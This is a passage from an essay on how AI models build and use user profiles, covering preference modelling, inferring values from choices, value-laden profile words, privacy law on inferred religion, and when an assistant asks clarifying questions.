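To train a language model, developers often show people two answers to a request and ask which is better. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which two people gave the same verdict only about 65% of the time. Some of this disagreement arises because the request doesn't include enough information. For example, a technical answer to a medical question may be better for a doctor and worse for a patient. Pitis and colleagues connect this to Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic judgments, since most of these verdicts would change if the person learned more about the situation.

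Pitis and colleagues propose splitting the task in two. The system first works out the context, such as who is asking and why, then predicts which answer is better in that context. They write *u*(*i*, *y*) for the utility of answer *y* for someone with intent *i*, which covers everything about the user that matters to the answer. The function *u* is the same for everybody, so all differences between users have to go into *i*. Arrow took the same approach when he put the ability to enjoy wine on his list of goods. Pitis and colleagues avoid the mistake Broome describes, because they compare two answers for the same intent and don't ask which intent a user would prefer to have.

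They also prove a limit on how wrong such a system can be. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two answers to a request, averaged over the possible contexts, and let Δ(*z*) be the difference in context *z*. The probability of that context is *p*(*z*), and a hat marks the system's estimate. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ *p*(*z*) × |Δ(*z*) − Δ̂(*z*)| + Σ |Δ̂(*z*)| × |*p*(*z*) − *p̂*(*z*)|,

where Σ means adding up over all contexts. The first sum is the error in judging the answers when the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context, which counts for more when the context makes a big difference to the answer.

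Suppose 20% of the people who ask about a rash are doctors and the rest are patients. The technical answer is better than the plain one by 4 for doctors and worse by 2 for patients, so Δ = 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8, and the plain answer is better on average. A system estimates the difference correctly for patients, but it estimates 3 for doctors and assumes that half the people asking are doctors. Its estimate of Δ is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so it chooses the technical answer. The estimate is off by 1.3. The first sum is 0.2 and the second, which comes from misjudging who is asking, is 1.5, so the limit on the error is 1.7.

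This average assumes that one point means as much to a doctor as to a patient. Rankings can't show this, because multiplying all the doctor's scores by ten would leave her ranking unchanged. The standard model relies on the extra assumption that people choose more consistently when the difference matters more to them, and that this relationship is the same for everyone.

Pitis and colleagues describe two extremes. If the context is empty, the system can't make a mistake about it, and all the error comes from predicting preferences. If the context is "The preferred response is this one", predicting the preference is trivial, but working out the context is as hard as writing the best answer. The second extreme shows the problem with treating every difference between people as a difference in circumstances. A description of a user's circumstances can always contain enough to determine the preference,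 but someone then has to find out what belongs in it, including what the user cares about.

To test whether models use context, the team had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs, in which the two contexts led to opposite preferences. One request was for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student on a nutrition course should prefer the draft about vitamins and the history of the dish, while a student entering a business competition should prefer the one about sales. Without the context, models could only guess and were right about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right 90% of the time when given a sentence stating what the answer should contain, and 75% of the time when given a description of the user's situation instead. A much smaller model that the team trained on similar examples scored 98.5% and 96.2%, respectively.

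Models of that period sometimes ignored context. When instructed to rate bad answers higher, the small version of Llama 3 Instruct still chose the answer people had originally preferred in 70% of comparisons, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 39%.

In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo chose between answers on behalf of five invented users. The trained model matched 53% of these choices with no information about the user and 80% with the user's full profile. It matched 64% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from two earlier choices, and 76% with one inferred from 32. The users, their choices and most of the contexts came from a language model, so real people may be harder to predict.

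Two later benchmarks, CUPID and VIBE-Bench, make the first half of the task harder by hiding the context in earlier conversations.

None of this work separates circumstances from values. The contexts Pitis and colleagues describe include a user's education, location and profession, but also a wish for a formal tone. A profile inferred from a user's choices can therefore predict the next choice well and still be wrong about the reasons for it.

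### Why choices alone can't reveal what someone values

Observing more of a user's choices would not necessarily correct a system's mistaken account of the reasons behind them. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that anyone inferring a person's goals from behaviour also has to know how that person turns goals into decisions, because many combinations of a goal and a decision procedure lead to exactly the same behaviour.

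Suppose a man plays a game on his phone from eleven until one every night, although he has to get up at six. The table gives four explanations, with invented scores for how much he wants each option.

| Playing | Sleeping | How he decides | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Chooses the higher score | Recommending similar games |
| 3 | 5 | Chooses whatever is fun immediately | A reminder to go to bed |
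| −5 | −3 | Chooses the lower score | Keeping the game away from him |
| 0 | 0 | Plays at eleven, whatever the scores | Nothing, because he doesn't mind what happens |

All four predict that he will play again tonight, so another hundred nights of the same behaviour wouldn't help an assistant choose between them. This problem is wider than telling a strict rule from a strong dislike, because in that case the assistant could at least assume that the person was choosing what they wanted.

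Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. The explanation in the third row is the same as the one in the first, but with every score and the decision rule reversed, so it takes hardly any extra information to describe. The fourth is even simpler. The second may be the most realistic, but a full account of how tired people make decisions would be long and complicated. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour the absurd explanations over the true one.

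People can still work out what their friends want because they make assumptions about how people decide. One is that hardly anyone consistently pursues what they want least. This assumption rules out the third explanation, which no observation could do because reversing both the scores and the rule never changes the predicted behaviour. The assumption is easy to overlook because it is so reasonable, but a developer has to build it into a system or have the system learn it from something other than the choices themselves.

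With that assumption, observing the man in different situations can help distinguish the explanations. Suppose the game starts making players wait 15 minutes before each round. He will probably wait if he really prefers playing to sleeping, but he may go to bed if he plays only because the fun is immediate. Going to bed would also count against the fourth explanation, that he plays whatever happens.

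An assistant can also ask, "Would you like a reminder at midnight?" His answer is evidence only if he usually means what he says, which is another assumption, though a sensible one. He might also say yes because he thinks he should want more sleep. If he keeps the reminder on for a month and goes to bed when it appears, the assistant has better evidence than either his answer or the late nights alone.

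Similar methods can help separate circumstances from values when nobody doubts that a person is choosing sensibly. A man who has booked the cheapest hotel on each of his last 20 trips may be short of money or may disapprove of spending it on hotels. Another 20 trips on the same budget would add little evidence, but a trip that his employer pays for would be more informative, because his own budget would no longer limit him. If he books a better hotel, money was probably the reason. If he still books the cheapest, he may disapprove of waste or be worried about what his manager will think of the bill, and the assistant could ask him which it is.

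## Profile entries that look factual but carry values

Suppose an assistant stores "frugal" for a man who always books the cheapest hotel. The word looks like a summary of his bookings, but it also implies that he chooses to spend little, which the bookings don't show. People seldom call a man frugal if he just has no money. They also usually mean the word as praise, so the entry adds a judgment of him that isn't in the bookings either.

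A value can enter a user model through the meaning of a word. It can also enter when an assistant infers what a user cares about from a plain fact, such as the user's home country.

### Words that describe and judge at once

"Frugal" is a thick term, a word that both describes and evaluates. Thin terms, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate without describing much. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he thought these concepts were both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". For example, a woman is courageous only if she has faced some danger, and calling her courageous normally gives other people a reason to admire her.

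The table shows three thick terms that might appear in a user model.

| Entry | What the assistant observed | A less flattering word |
|---|---|---|
| Frugal | He booked the cheapest hotel on 20 trips | Stingy |
| Observant | She asks for prayer times and halal restaurants | Rigid |
| Healthy eater | He orders salad most lunchtimes | Faddy |

The man's bookings show only that he spends little on hotels. A system that summarizes them in a few words could write "short of money", which is a circumstance, or "frugal", which suggests a value, with no further evidence for either.

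Calling a user "frugal" also adds the approval of whoever wrote the entry. The user may be proud of never wasting money, or he may hate having to watch his spending. "Healthy eater" has a similar problem because the reader can't tell whose idea of health it reflects. A meal planner using that entry might suggest light, low-fat dinners to a man who is training for a marathon and needs 3,500 calories a day.

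### Can the description be separated from the evaluation?

An obvious remedy is to split each thick term into a neutral description and a judgment, and store them separately. John McDowell argued in 1981 that this isn't always possible. His argument has these steps:

1. If "frugal" were a neutral description with approval added, the description alone would determine which people the word applies to.
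2. An outsider who saw no point in being frugal could then learn the description and predict whom others would call frugal.
3. An outsider couldn't do this, because new cases depend on what people admire about frugality.
4. "Frugal" is therefore not a neutral description with approval added.

Many people would call it frugal to spend £400 on a coat that will last 20 years, but probably not to drive 20 miles to save £2 on petrol. A rule such as "spends less than other people" gets the coat wrong, and anyone trying to improve the rule soon needs words like "wasteful" or "worthwhile", which are also evaluative. In a passage quoted in Mises Review, Putnam similarly says that nobody can state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" without using that word or a synonym.

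Hare replied that people can already use thick terms neutrally, by putting them in quotation marks or saying them in a certain tone of voice. He also thought that an outsider could work out whether such a term applied to a new case from what past cases had in common. McDowell's supporters answer that what the cases have in common is itself a matter of evaluation. A language model that labelled users much as people do wouldn't settle this, because it would have learned from text by people who understand the point of being frugal, and so wouldn't be an outsider in McDowell's sense.

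Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka found a way to accept McDowell's claim about outsiders without accepting his conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives their analysis of courage, in which a courageous act is good because it involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. The analysis separates description from evaluation, but an outsider still couldn't apply it without knowing which goods are worth the harm. Similarly, being frugal might mean giving up spending for the sake of something worth more. This account seems better than McDowell's because it explains why the coat is a hard case without making "frugal" impossible to analyse.

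The approval may not even be part of the word's meaning. Simon Blackburn points out that "frugal" is a criticism of someone whose main job is providing hospitality. If a user runs a hotel and guests call her breakfasts frugal, an assistant shouldn't record this as a compliment.

In his encyclopedia entry, Pekka Väyrynen draws on how people use "chaste". Those who reject the sexual morality behind the word avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" If the approval were simply part of what "Isolde is chaste" asserts, it should disappear from the denial and the question, since neither says that she is chaste. It remains in both, which suggests that the approval comes from how people use the word. But it sounds contradictory to call an act cruel and "not bad in any way for it", which is evidence for the other side. Brent Kyle also argues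 that someone who rejects the ideal might avoid the question only because asking it treats chastity as a real possibility.

Väyrynen's examples matter for user models whichever explanation is right. A Muslim who drinks wine and prays when he feels like it may object to the entry "not observant", even though the word is negated. He may also dislike the question "Are you observant?", because both the entry and the question apply a standard he doesn't accept. The entries "drinks wine" and "prays occasionally" avoid applying that standard.

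### What to write in the user model

If McDowell and Putnam are right, replacing "frugal" with a list of purchases loses information, because the list doesn't show how the user would judge the coat. If Hare is right, a good enough description could replace the word, and the approval it expresses could go in a separate entry or be left out. A designer doesn't have to choose between them, because the assistant can store "calls himself frugal" next to the hotel bookings, which keeps the word and shows that it came from the user. If the user never described himself that way, the assistant only needs to store the bookings.

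If Philippa Foot was right, storing only the facts wouldn't avoid the evaluation. She argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, which is a criticism. Hare's reply, adapted to another word, is that the same reasoning would take people from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd" and so to "this is bad in a way", yet plenty of people accept the first and reject the last. Foot could say that refusing to call something lewd doesn't stop it being lewd, just as refusing to call a dried plum a prune doesn't stop it being one. But an assistant can record what someone did without saying whether it was bad, and a user who disagrees with the usual verdict can still accept the record as accurate.

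Thick terms cause the most trouble for a strict distinction between facts and values, on which evaluations only express attitudes and can't state facts. "Cruel" is an evaluation, yet it seems to be a fact that a man who beats his dog is cruel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the strict distinction with a weaker one, on which descriptive words are those that don't evaluate, and an evaluation may also state a fact. Thick terms don't refute the weaker distinction. Putnam objected to a dichotomy that was supposed to sort every statement, but he accepted that a more modest distinction could be useful for particular purposes. The philosopher Darlei Dall'Agnol accepts many of Putnam's criticisms but still argues that there are reasons to distinguish facts from values.

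The boundary between circumstances and values would still hold even if Putnam had refuted both versions, because the entries on both sides are facts about a person. The arguments about "cruel" and "chaste" give designers a reason to be careful with thick terms, but they don't affect entries such as "allergic to peanuts".

### What changes when a model knows where a user is from

An assistant can draw conclusions about a user's values even from a neutral, carefully worded fact. For example, a language model may treat "The user is from Egypt" as a clue to what the user thinks about religion or the role of women.

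Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about social, political and moral issues. They put the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic with Egypt and Spanish with Mexico. Each model answered each question in four conditions:

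- in the local language, with no country mentioned
- after the user said, for example, "I am from Egypt"
- after an instruction to answer as if the model were from Egypt
- after a request to predict how someone from Egypt would answer.

The researchers used a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how far an answer moved from the model's answer to the same question in English with no country mentioned. They also measured how much closer it moved to the answers of survey respondents interviewed in that language and country. On this second measure, a negative number means the answer moved further away.

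| Model | Movement, local language only | Movement after "I am from …" | Closer to the survey after "I am from …" | Closer to the survey when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.169 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

When the user named a country, the answers moved by 0.150 to 0.169, but they came at most 0.038 closer to what people there had said. Qwen's answers ended up slightly further away.

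Much of that movement came from the change of language, since the answers moved by 0.105 to 0.137 even when nobody mentioned a country. The scale also makes small gains likely, because a model gives one answer while a population is divided. Suppose 62% of people in a country answer yes to a question and 38% answer no. A model that switches from no to yes moves by 1, the maximum, but its distance from the survey falls only from 0.62 to 0.38, a gain of 0.24.

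The scale can't explain everything, though, because three of the four models came clearly closer to the survey when asked for a prediction. GPT-5.4 gained 0.073 when asked to predict, about ten times as much as when the user only mentioned a country. So a user who says "I am from Egypt" may get an answer that differs from both what the model would otherwise have said and its best guess about Egyptians.

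Even the predictions were uneven. They improved most on questions about religion but were weak on trust in institutions and on democracy. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the survey answers were closer to the models' starting point. This suggests that the models predict the best-known differences between countries better than the finer ones.

### Why a changed answer isn't necessarily a better one

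Wedgwood and colleagues note that the question "Am I old enough to drive?" should get different answers in different countries. A 17-year-old can drive alone in Britain but has to wait until 18 in Italy. The user's country is a circumstance here because it determines which law applies, and an assistant that ignored it would give bad advice.

The World Values Survey also asks whether men make better political leaders than women. If that question has a right answer, it is the same wherever the user lives. A model that moves towards the majority view in the user's country would predict the survey results better but might give the user a worse answer. Wedgwood and colleagues say that coming closer to the survey doesn't make an answer correct in any moral or political sense.

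The survey also describes a population rather than individual users. If 90% of people in a country say that God is very important in their lives, an assistant that assumes this of every user there doesn't help the other 10%. Giving the same answer in every country isn't neutral either, because the model's English answer reflects its training. The figures can show that a model treats a user's country as evidence about values, but someone still has to decide whether it should do so for a particular question.

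An assistant can use the profile entry "Lives in Egypt" to answer questions about visas, prices, opening hours or the law. When the question is about what is right, it should ignore the entry unless the user asks what people in Egypt think.

### Comparing group membership with measured values

A designer who wants an assistant to account for a person's values could measure them instead of guessing from the person's group. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) compared the two approaches. The researchers started with 959 people from a nationally representative US sample who had completed a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. The questionnaire scores each person on 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for people close to them. From these results, the researchers chose 152 profiles that differed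 as much as possible.

A language model then wrote 1,501 situations in which two values conflicted, each ending in a request for advice. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave the advice with different amounts of information about the user. Another language model rated how strongly each reply expressed each relevant value. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own ordering of the values, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

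| What the model had | Correlation with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| All 19 value scores, in words | 0.292 |
| The values most relevant to the request | 0.372 |
| The same values, plus extra training for each value | 0.522 |

Knowing four facts about the user's demographic group made almost no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern, with 0.064 for no information, 0.067 for demographics and 0.354 for the most relevant values.

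To find the relevant values, the system scores how much the user cares about each value, compared with their own average, and multiplies that score by 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much the request involves the value. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill. She scores 1.1 for achievement, 0.4 for care and −0.8 for tradition, and the request involves achievement and care fully (1) and tradition partly (0.5). The products are 1.1, 0.4 and −0.4, so the system instructs the model to emphasize achievement and care and to give less weight to tradition. If she also scores 1.5 for pleasure, but the request doesn't involve it, the product is 0 and the system ignores pleasure.

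The result counts against using demographics to infer values, but perhaps less strongly than the table suggests. Selecting the most varied profiles may have excluded many people who are typical of their group, for whom demographics would have been a better guide. The situations were artificial, and the scores depend on how a language model identifies each value in text. When 51 people rated the replies, ratings for the values the system emphasized rose by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale.

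Replies were also a worse match for people who mainly valued power or achievement than for people who cared most about others, probably because the models already lean towards helping other people. The model's reasoning also got somewhat worse with the strongest method. Human raters scored its replies 3.88 out of 5 for logic, compared with 4.10 for replies without personalization.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that advice matching a person's values will probably persuade them more easily. A company could use the same profile to sell things or win votes. They therefore call value profiles sensitive personal data and say that systems should collect them only with informed consent that people can withdraw.

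### How people react to values taken from their chats

A 57-item questionnaire takes time, so a company might prefer to infer the scores from conversations. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried this with 20 people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks. The participants chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot told to act like a curious friend. Its instructions didn't mention values. A language model then used the chats to answer Schwartz's questionnaire on each person's behalf, and the researchers interviewed the participants about the results.

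The model's answers matched the participants' own exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. This is only somewhat better than chance, since two dice rolls would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. When participants saw charts of their own answers and the model's, without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 thought their own described them better.

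Some of the model's mistakes came from reading values into circumstances or small details. One man had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and the model cited it when it rated him 2 out of 6 for wanting to be wealthy. He had given himself 5 and called the connection "super forced". The model also treated silence as indifference. It gave another man 2 for caring about his country's security because the subject had never come up, although he had given himself 5.

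That second man's reaction is more worrying than the mistake because it suggests that the system, as with laddering, may help create the values it records. After reading the model's explanation, he began to agree that he didn't really think about national security. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up something he cared about because the explanation was fluent.

Self-reports can be wrong too. One woman realized from the model's answers that she had misread some of the questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale. It can therefore be useful for an assistant to ask a user about a value it has inferred, as long as it doesn't record the inference as the user's answer.

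By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, but 17 were worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. Yun and colleagues argue that users should be able to see what a system has inferred about them and withdraw their permission.

### When a diet reveals a religion

European law already restricts some of these inferences. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars companies from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or ethnic origin, as well as data about health and sexual orientation.

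"Observant Muslim" reveals a religious belief. "Never orders pork" doesn't mention religion, but the EU Court of Justice has ruled that data can belong to a special category because of what someone could infer from it. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including their partner's name. An ethics commission published information from the declarations online. In August 2022, the Court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, and that Article 9 therefore covered it.

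The ruling suggests that a diet recorded in a user model can count as religious data if it points to a religion, but it is less clear how strongly it has to do so. A partner's name often reveals sexual orientation almost directly, while avoiding pork is weaker evidence of religion because people do it for many reasons. In a 2024 case about a pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon, C-21/23, the Court treated orders as health data even though the medicines were only probably for the customer. But if any clue were enough, almost every shopping list would reveal a special category of data.

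Several entries together can reveal more than any one of them. A user who avoids pork and alcohol, looks for halal restaurants and asks for breakfast before dawn throughout Ramadan is very probably Muslim. An assistant that stores all four has in practice recorded her religion, even if no entry names it. Replacing "observant" with neutral descriptions solves the problem with the thick term, but the information still falls under Article 9.

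Like OpenAI's memory policy, the GDPR's list of sensitive data groups a peanut allergy with a religious belief. It leaves out both income and a dislike of waste, so it doesn't separate circumstances from values either. For a single dinner order, an assistant can follow the user's instructions and store nothing. Before saving them for next time, it can ask, "Shall I save that you eat halal?" and explain that this may reveal the user's religion.

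## Drawing the boundary for a purpose

Suppose a user lets her assistant save "I keep kosher". The assistant still has to decide how to use the entry based on what she asks for. She would expect a shopping list to leave out prawns without comment. But if she asks whether to go on keeping kosher, an answer that takes the rule for granted doesn't help her.

Under the pragmatic proposal, the assistant classifies a stored entry again for each request, based on how it would use the entry. An entry is a fixed input if the user has already settled the matter and the assistant only has to work within that decision. It is an open question if answering the request would mean settling something the user hasn't, such as whether to keep a rule or how it applies to a new case.

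Circumstances can be open questions too. A budget of $60 a week is a fixed input to a dinner plan, but not to the question "should I look for a better-paid job?" Even a peanut allergy becomes an open question if the user asks about immunotherapy, which builds up tolerance through small doses of peanut. The proposed line is therefore a different one, not a more accurate version of the line between circumstances and values. It still serves the original aim of letting an assistant adapt to its user without telling her what she already thinks.

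### One entry and four requests

An assistant can apply a relevant entry silently, apply it and say so, ask the user, or set out the considerations without assuming an answer.

If a user has said "I keep kosher," an assistant can apply this to her weekly shopping list without mentioning it. It leaves out pork and shellfish and doesn't plan meals that combine meat with dairy. She will read the list before she buys anything, and a weekly reminder would be tiresome. If she asks for restaurants near her office, the assistant should add, "I've only included kosher restaurants," because she can't see which ones it left out and may be booking for someone else.

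A wedding reply card that offers chicken, salmon or a vegetarian dish is a harder case. Some people who keep kosher at home will eat fish or vegetarian food from an ordinary kitchen, while others eat only food prepared under a rabbi's supervision. The entry doesn't show which she does, so the assistant should ask, "Would the salmon or the vegetarian dish be all right, or do you need a kosher meal?"

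If she asks "should I go on keeping it?", the assistant can use the entry to work out what "it" is, but not as a reason for either answer. It would argue for continuing if it took the entry as a sign of what she wants to hear, and might argue for stopping if it took her question as a sign of doubt. It should set out reasons people give on both sides and leave the decision to her. A clarifying question can't replace this, because she hasn't decided yet and so couldn't answer it. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) includes the user's ability to answer among the conditions for a good clarifying question.

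### A rule for when to ask

The assistant can choose between these treatments in four steps:

1. If a good answer would be the same without the entry, ignore the entry.
2. If the user is asking whether to keep, change or give up what the entry describes, leave the matter open.
3. Otherwise, ask if a wrong guess would cost more, on average, than a question.
4. If a question isn't worthwhile, apply the entry, and say so if the user couldn't otherwise tell that it had changed the answer.

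The third step needs some arithmetic. If *q* is the chance that the assistant's guess is wrong and *L* is the cost of a wrong guess, guessing costs *qL* on average. If a question costs *c*, the assistant should ask when *qL* > *c*, or

*q* > *c* / *L*.

Suppose a wrong guess is 20 times as bad as asking a question. The assistant should then ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/20, or 5%. With a 3% chance of error, guessing is on average 0.6 times as bad as asking, but with a 10% chance it is twice as bad.

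| Situation | Cost of asking | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping list that she checks before paying | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| The wedding reply card, counting only her dinner | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| The same card, counting the couple's wasted money and embarrassment | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| A non-refundable catering order for 100 guests | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The reply card, when she is busy and a question would interrupt her | 5 | 20 | 25% |

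The threshold for asking is high for the shopping list because the user can cross out a mistake. It is lower for the catering order, where the stakes are high and a mistake can't be undone. A mistake on the reply card would also cause problems for the couple, who have no say in whether the assistant asks, so the assistant should consider those problems even if the user forgets to.

Telling the user about a guess can be better than asking her a question. Suppose the assistant ticks the vegetarian dish, then shows her the card with a note explaining the choice before sending it. If reading the note counts as a loss of 0.2 and correcting a mistake as a loss of 2, a 10% chance of error makes the average loss 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, compared with 1 for asking and 2 for guessing silently. If the chance of error is 40%, the note and the question have the same average loss.

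*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that makes this comparison. It considers several things the user might mean, simulates her answer to a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve the result. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When the simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant rightly asked fewer questions.

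Most of the numbers in such calculations are guesses, usually including the chance of error. A designer only needs to know how many times worse a mistake is than a question, but nobody has measured how many interruptions are as bad as going hungry at a wedding dinner. The rule is therefore most useful when the case isn't close. If about half of the users who keep kosher would refuse the vegetarian dish, asking is right as long as a mistake is more than twice as bad as a question.

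People seem to follow a rough version of the rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues asked 125 people how a bartender should respond to "What drinks do you have?" Participants chose a clarifying question more often when the customer's tastes were unclear, especially if the list of drinks was long. In a second experiment, people were more willing to ask when a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door than when it meant opening the wrong cupboard, but only by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Introducing some uncertainty added about 20 points.

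### Do models ask when they should?

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested 21 models on ten sets of questions, from mathematics to social situations. They created 100 personas who wanted things explained differently, for instance with more reassurance or less jargon. Each model answered with no information about the persona, after a chance to ask up to five questions, and with the persona's preferences supplied in full. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the questions achieved:

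100 × (score after asking − score with no information) / (score with full information − score with no information).

If a model scores 3.0 with no information, 4.0 with full information and 2.8 after asking, the result is −20, meaning its attempt to personalize made the answer a worse match. The result was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29%). Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to match the personas better. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions, asking more improved the match on social reasoning and worsened it on mathematics and science. Personalization also reduced accuracy, from 65.2% with no information to 60.1% after asking.

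The personas were simulated, and their preferences were only about how to explain things, so the results don't show how well models ask about convictions. The models are also old now. Still, the experiment shows that a model can ask a question and then make poor use of the answer.

A model may also detect that a request is unclear and answer anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Most models recognized the majority of ambiguous questions when told to look for them. Without that instruction, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time, and even less often when the researchers supplied background passages. A user model also provides background, so it might reduce clarifying questions too, though Su and Cardie didn't test this.

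More reasoning doesn't solve the problem, and instructions don't reliably solve it either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models relying on prompting alone either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help.

Models can also ignore the penalty for asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studied simulated robots that had failed at a task and could act on their own diagnosis or ask a person, whose answer was right 80% of the time. The penalty was 1 for a correct repair, 11 in total for a wrong one, and 3 for a question. At these penalties, a robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. That threshold falls to 24% if the penalty for a question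 is 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask. The models controlling the robots didn't adjust how often they asked when the penalty for a question quadrupled. Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers should base the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties, because the models' confidence didn't predict whether they were right.

Comparing the options explicitly seems to work better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an assistant that does this in a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as the assistant did.

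### Memory applied where it doesn't belong

The first step of the rule, ignoring entries that don't matter, is also difficult for models. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. The memory is accurate but irrelevant to choosing a hotel.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) gave 18 models 200 requests with memories from unrelated parts of the user's life. The median model let an irrelevant memory distort its answer in 53% of cases. That figure overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers selected cases that tended to cause failures and counted a case as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed in 4% of cases.

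Filtering out memories that don't resemble the request isn't enough. A strict filter cut the average failure rate on these cases from 50% to zero, but it raised the rate at which models failed to make full use of helpful memories from 20% to 97%. "I keep kosher" matters a great deal to the request "fill in this reply card", although the two don't look much alike. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that systems should decide whether to use a memory based on the task or the user's intent, which is close to the pragmatic proposal.

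A stored preference can be relevant to a request and still affect more of the answer than it should. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, with and without the stored line "Prefers short, simple answers". Without the line, 4% to 16% of answers omitted something critical, such as a warning about carbon monoxide for a user who wants to run a generator near an attached garage. With it, 12% to 64% did, and most of those incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

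Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own priorities. Models almost never chose for the user without the stored line, but did so in 3% to 38% of answers with it, depending on the model. In one answer, the model chose the train to Edinburgh over a flight for a parent, partly because of the carbon footprint, without explaining the trade-off. The user had said how long she likes answers to be, but not how much she cares about emissions.

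Cahyono found that most models admitted omissions when told to, but much of the omitted information was still missing. Four of the five models did better when they listed the essential points before looking at the user's profile, then shortened the answer. Here the preference for brevity is taken as given and affects only the wording.

### How doctors ask about values

Financial advisers have to ask about a client's finances and risk tolerance separately, but there is more evidence from medicine about the effects of asking such questions. In shared decision-making, a clinician explains the options and their likely results, the patient explains what matters to her, and they choose together. For example, many women with early breast cancer can choose between having the lump removed and then radiotherapy, or having the whole breast removed, with similar chances of survival. The surgeon can tell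 a patient those chances, but the choice also depends on how much she would mind losing a breast, which only she knows.

Many clinics use decision aids, such as leaflets or websites, that include exercises to help patients work out what matters to them. *Clarifying values*, a review of these exercises, defines them as helping people judge options "within a specific decision context". The exercises don't produce a general list of the patient's values for every later decision.

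A patient may tell her surgeon that she lives two hours from the hospital and would choose the larger operation to avoid weeks of travelling for radiotherapy. The surgeon doesn't need to decide whether this is a circumstance or a value, because it affects her choice either way. Medicine also draws its line for a purpose, because what matters is that the surgeon knows the medical facts and the patient has to make the decision.

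*The Meaning of Screening*, a study of an educational game about prenatal screening, cites a 2024 Cochrane review of 209 randomized trials with more than 107,000 participants. The review found that decision aids raised patients' knowledge by 12 points out of 100 and made them nearly twice as likely to judge risks accurately, with no evidence of harm.

Asking about values has a smaller effect on its own. *Clarifying Values*, a later review of trials of 43 methods, found that explicit exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by 4 percentage points and made patients slightly less conflicted about their decisions. But Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that an exercise brought choices closer to patients' values without making patients feel clearer or less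 conflicted. An effect of this size justifies a few minutes of questions before surgery, but not when someone wants help with a shopping list.

### Objections to a line that moves

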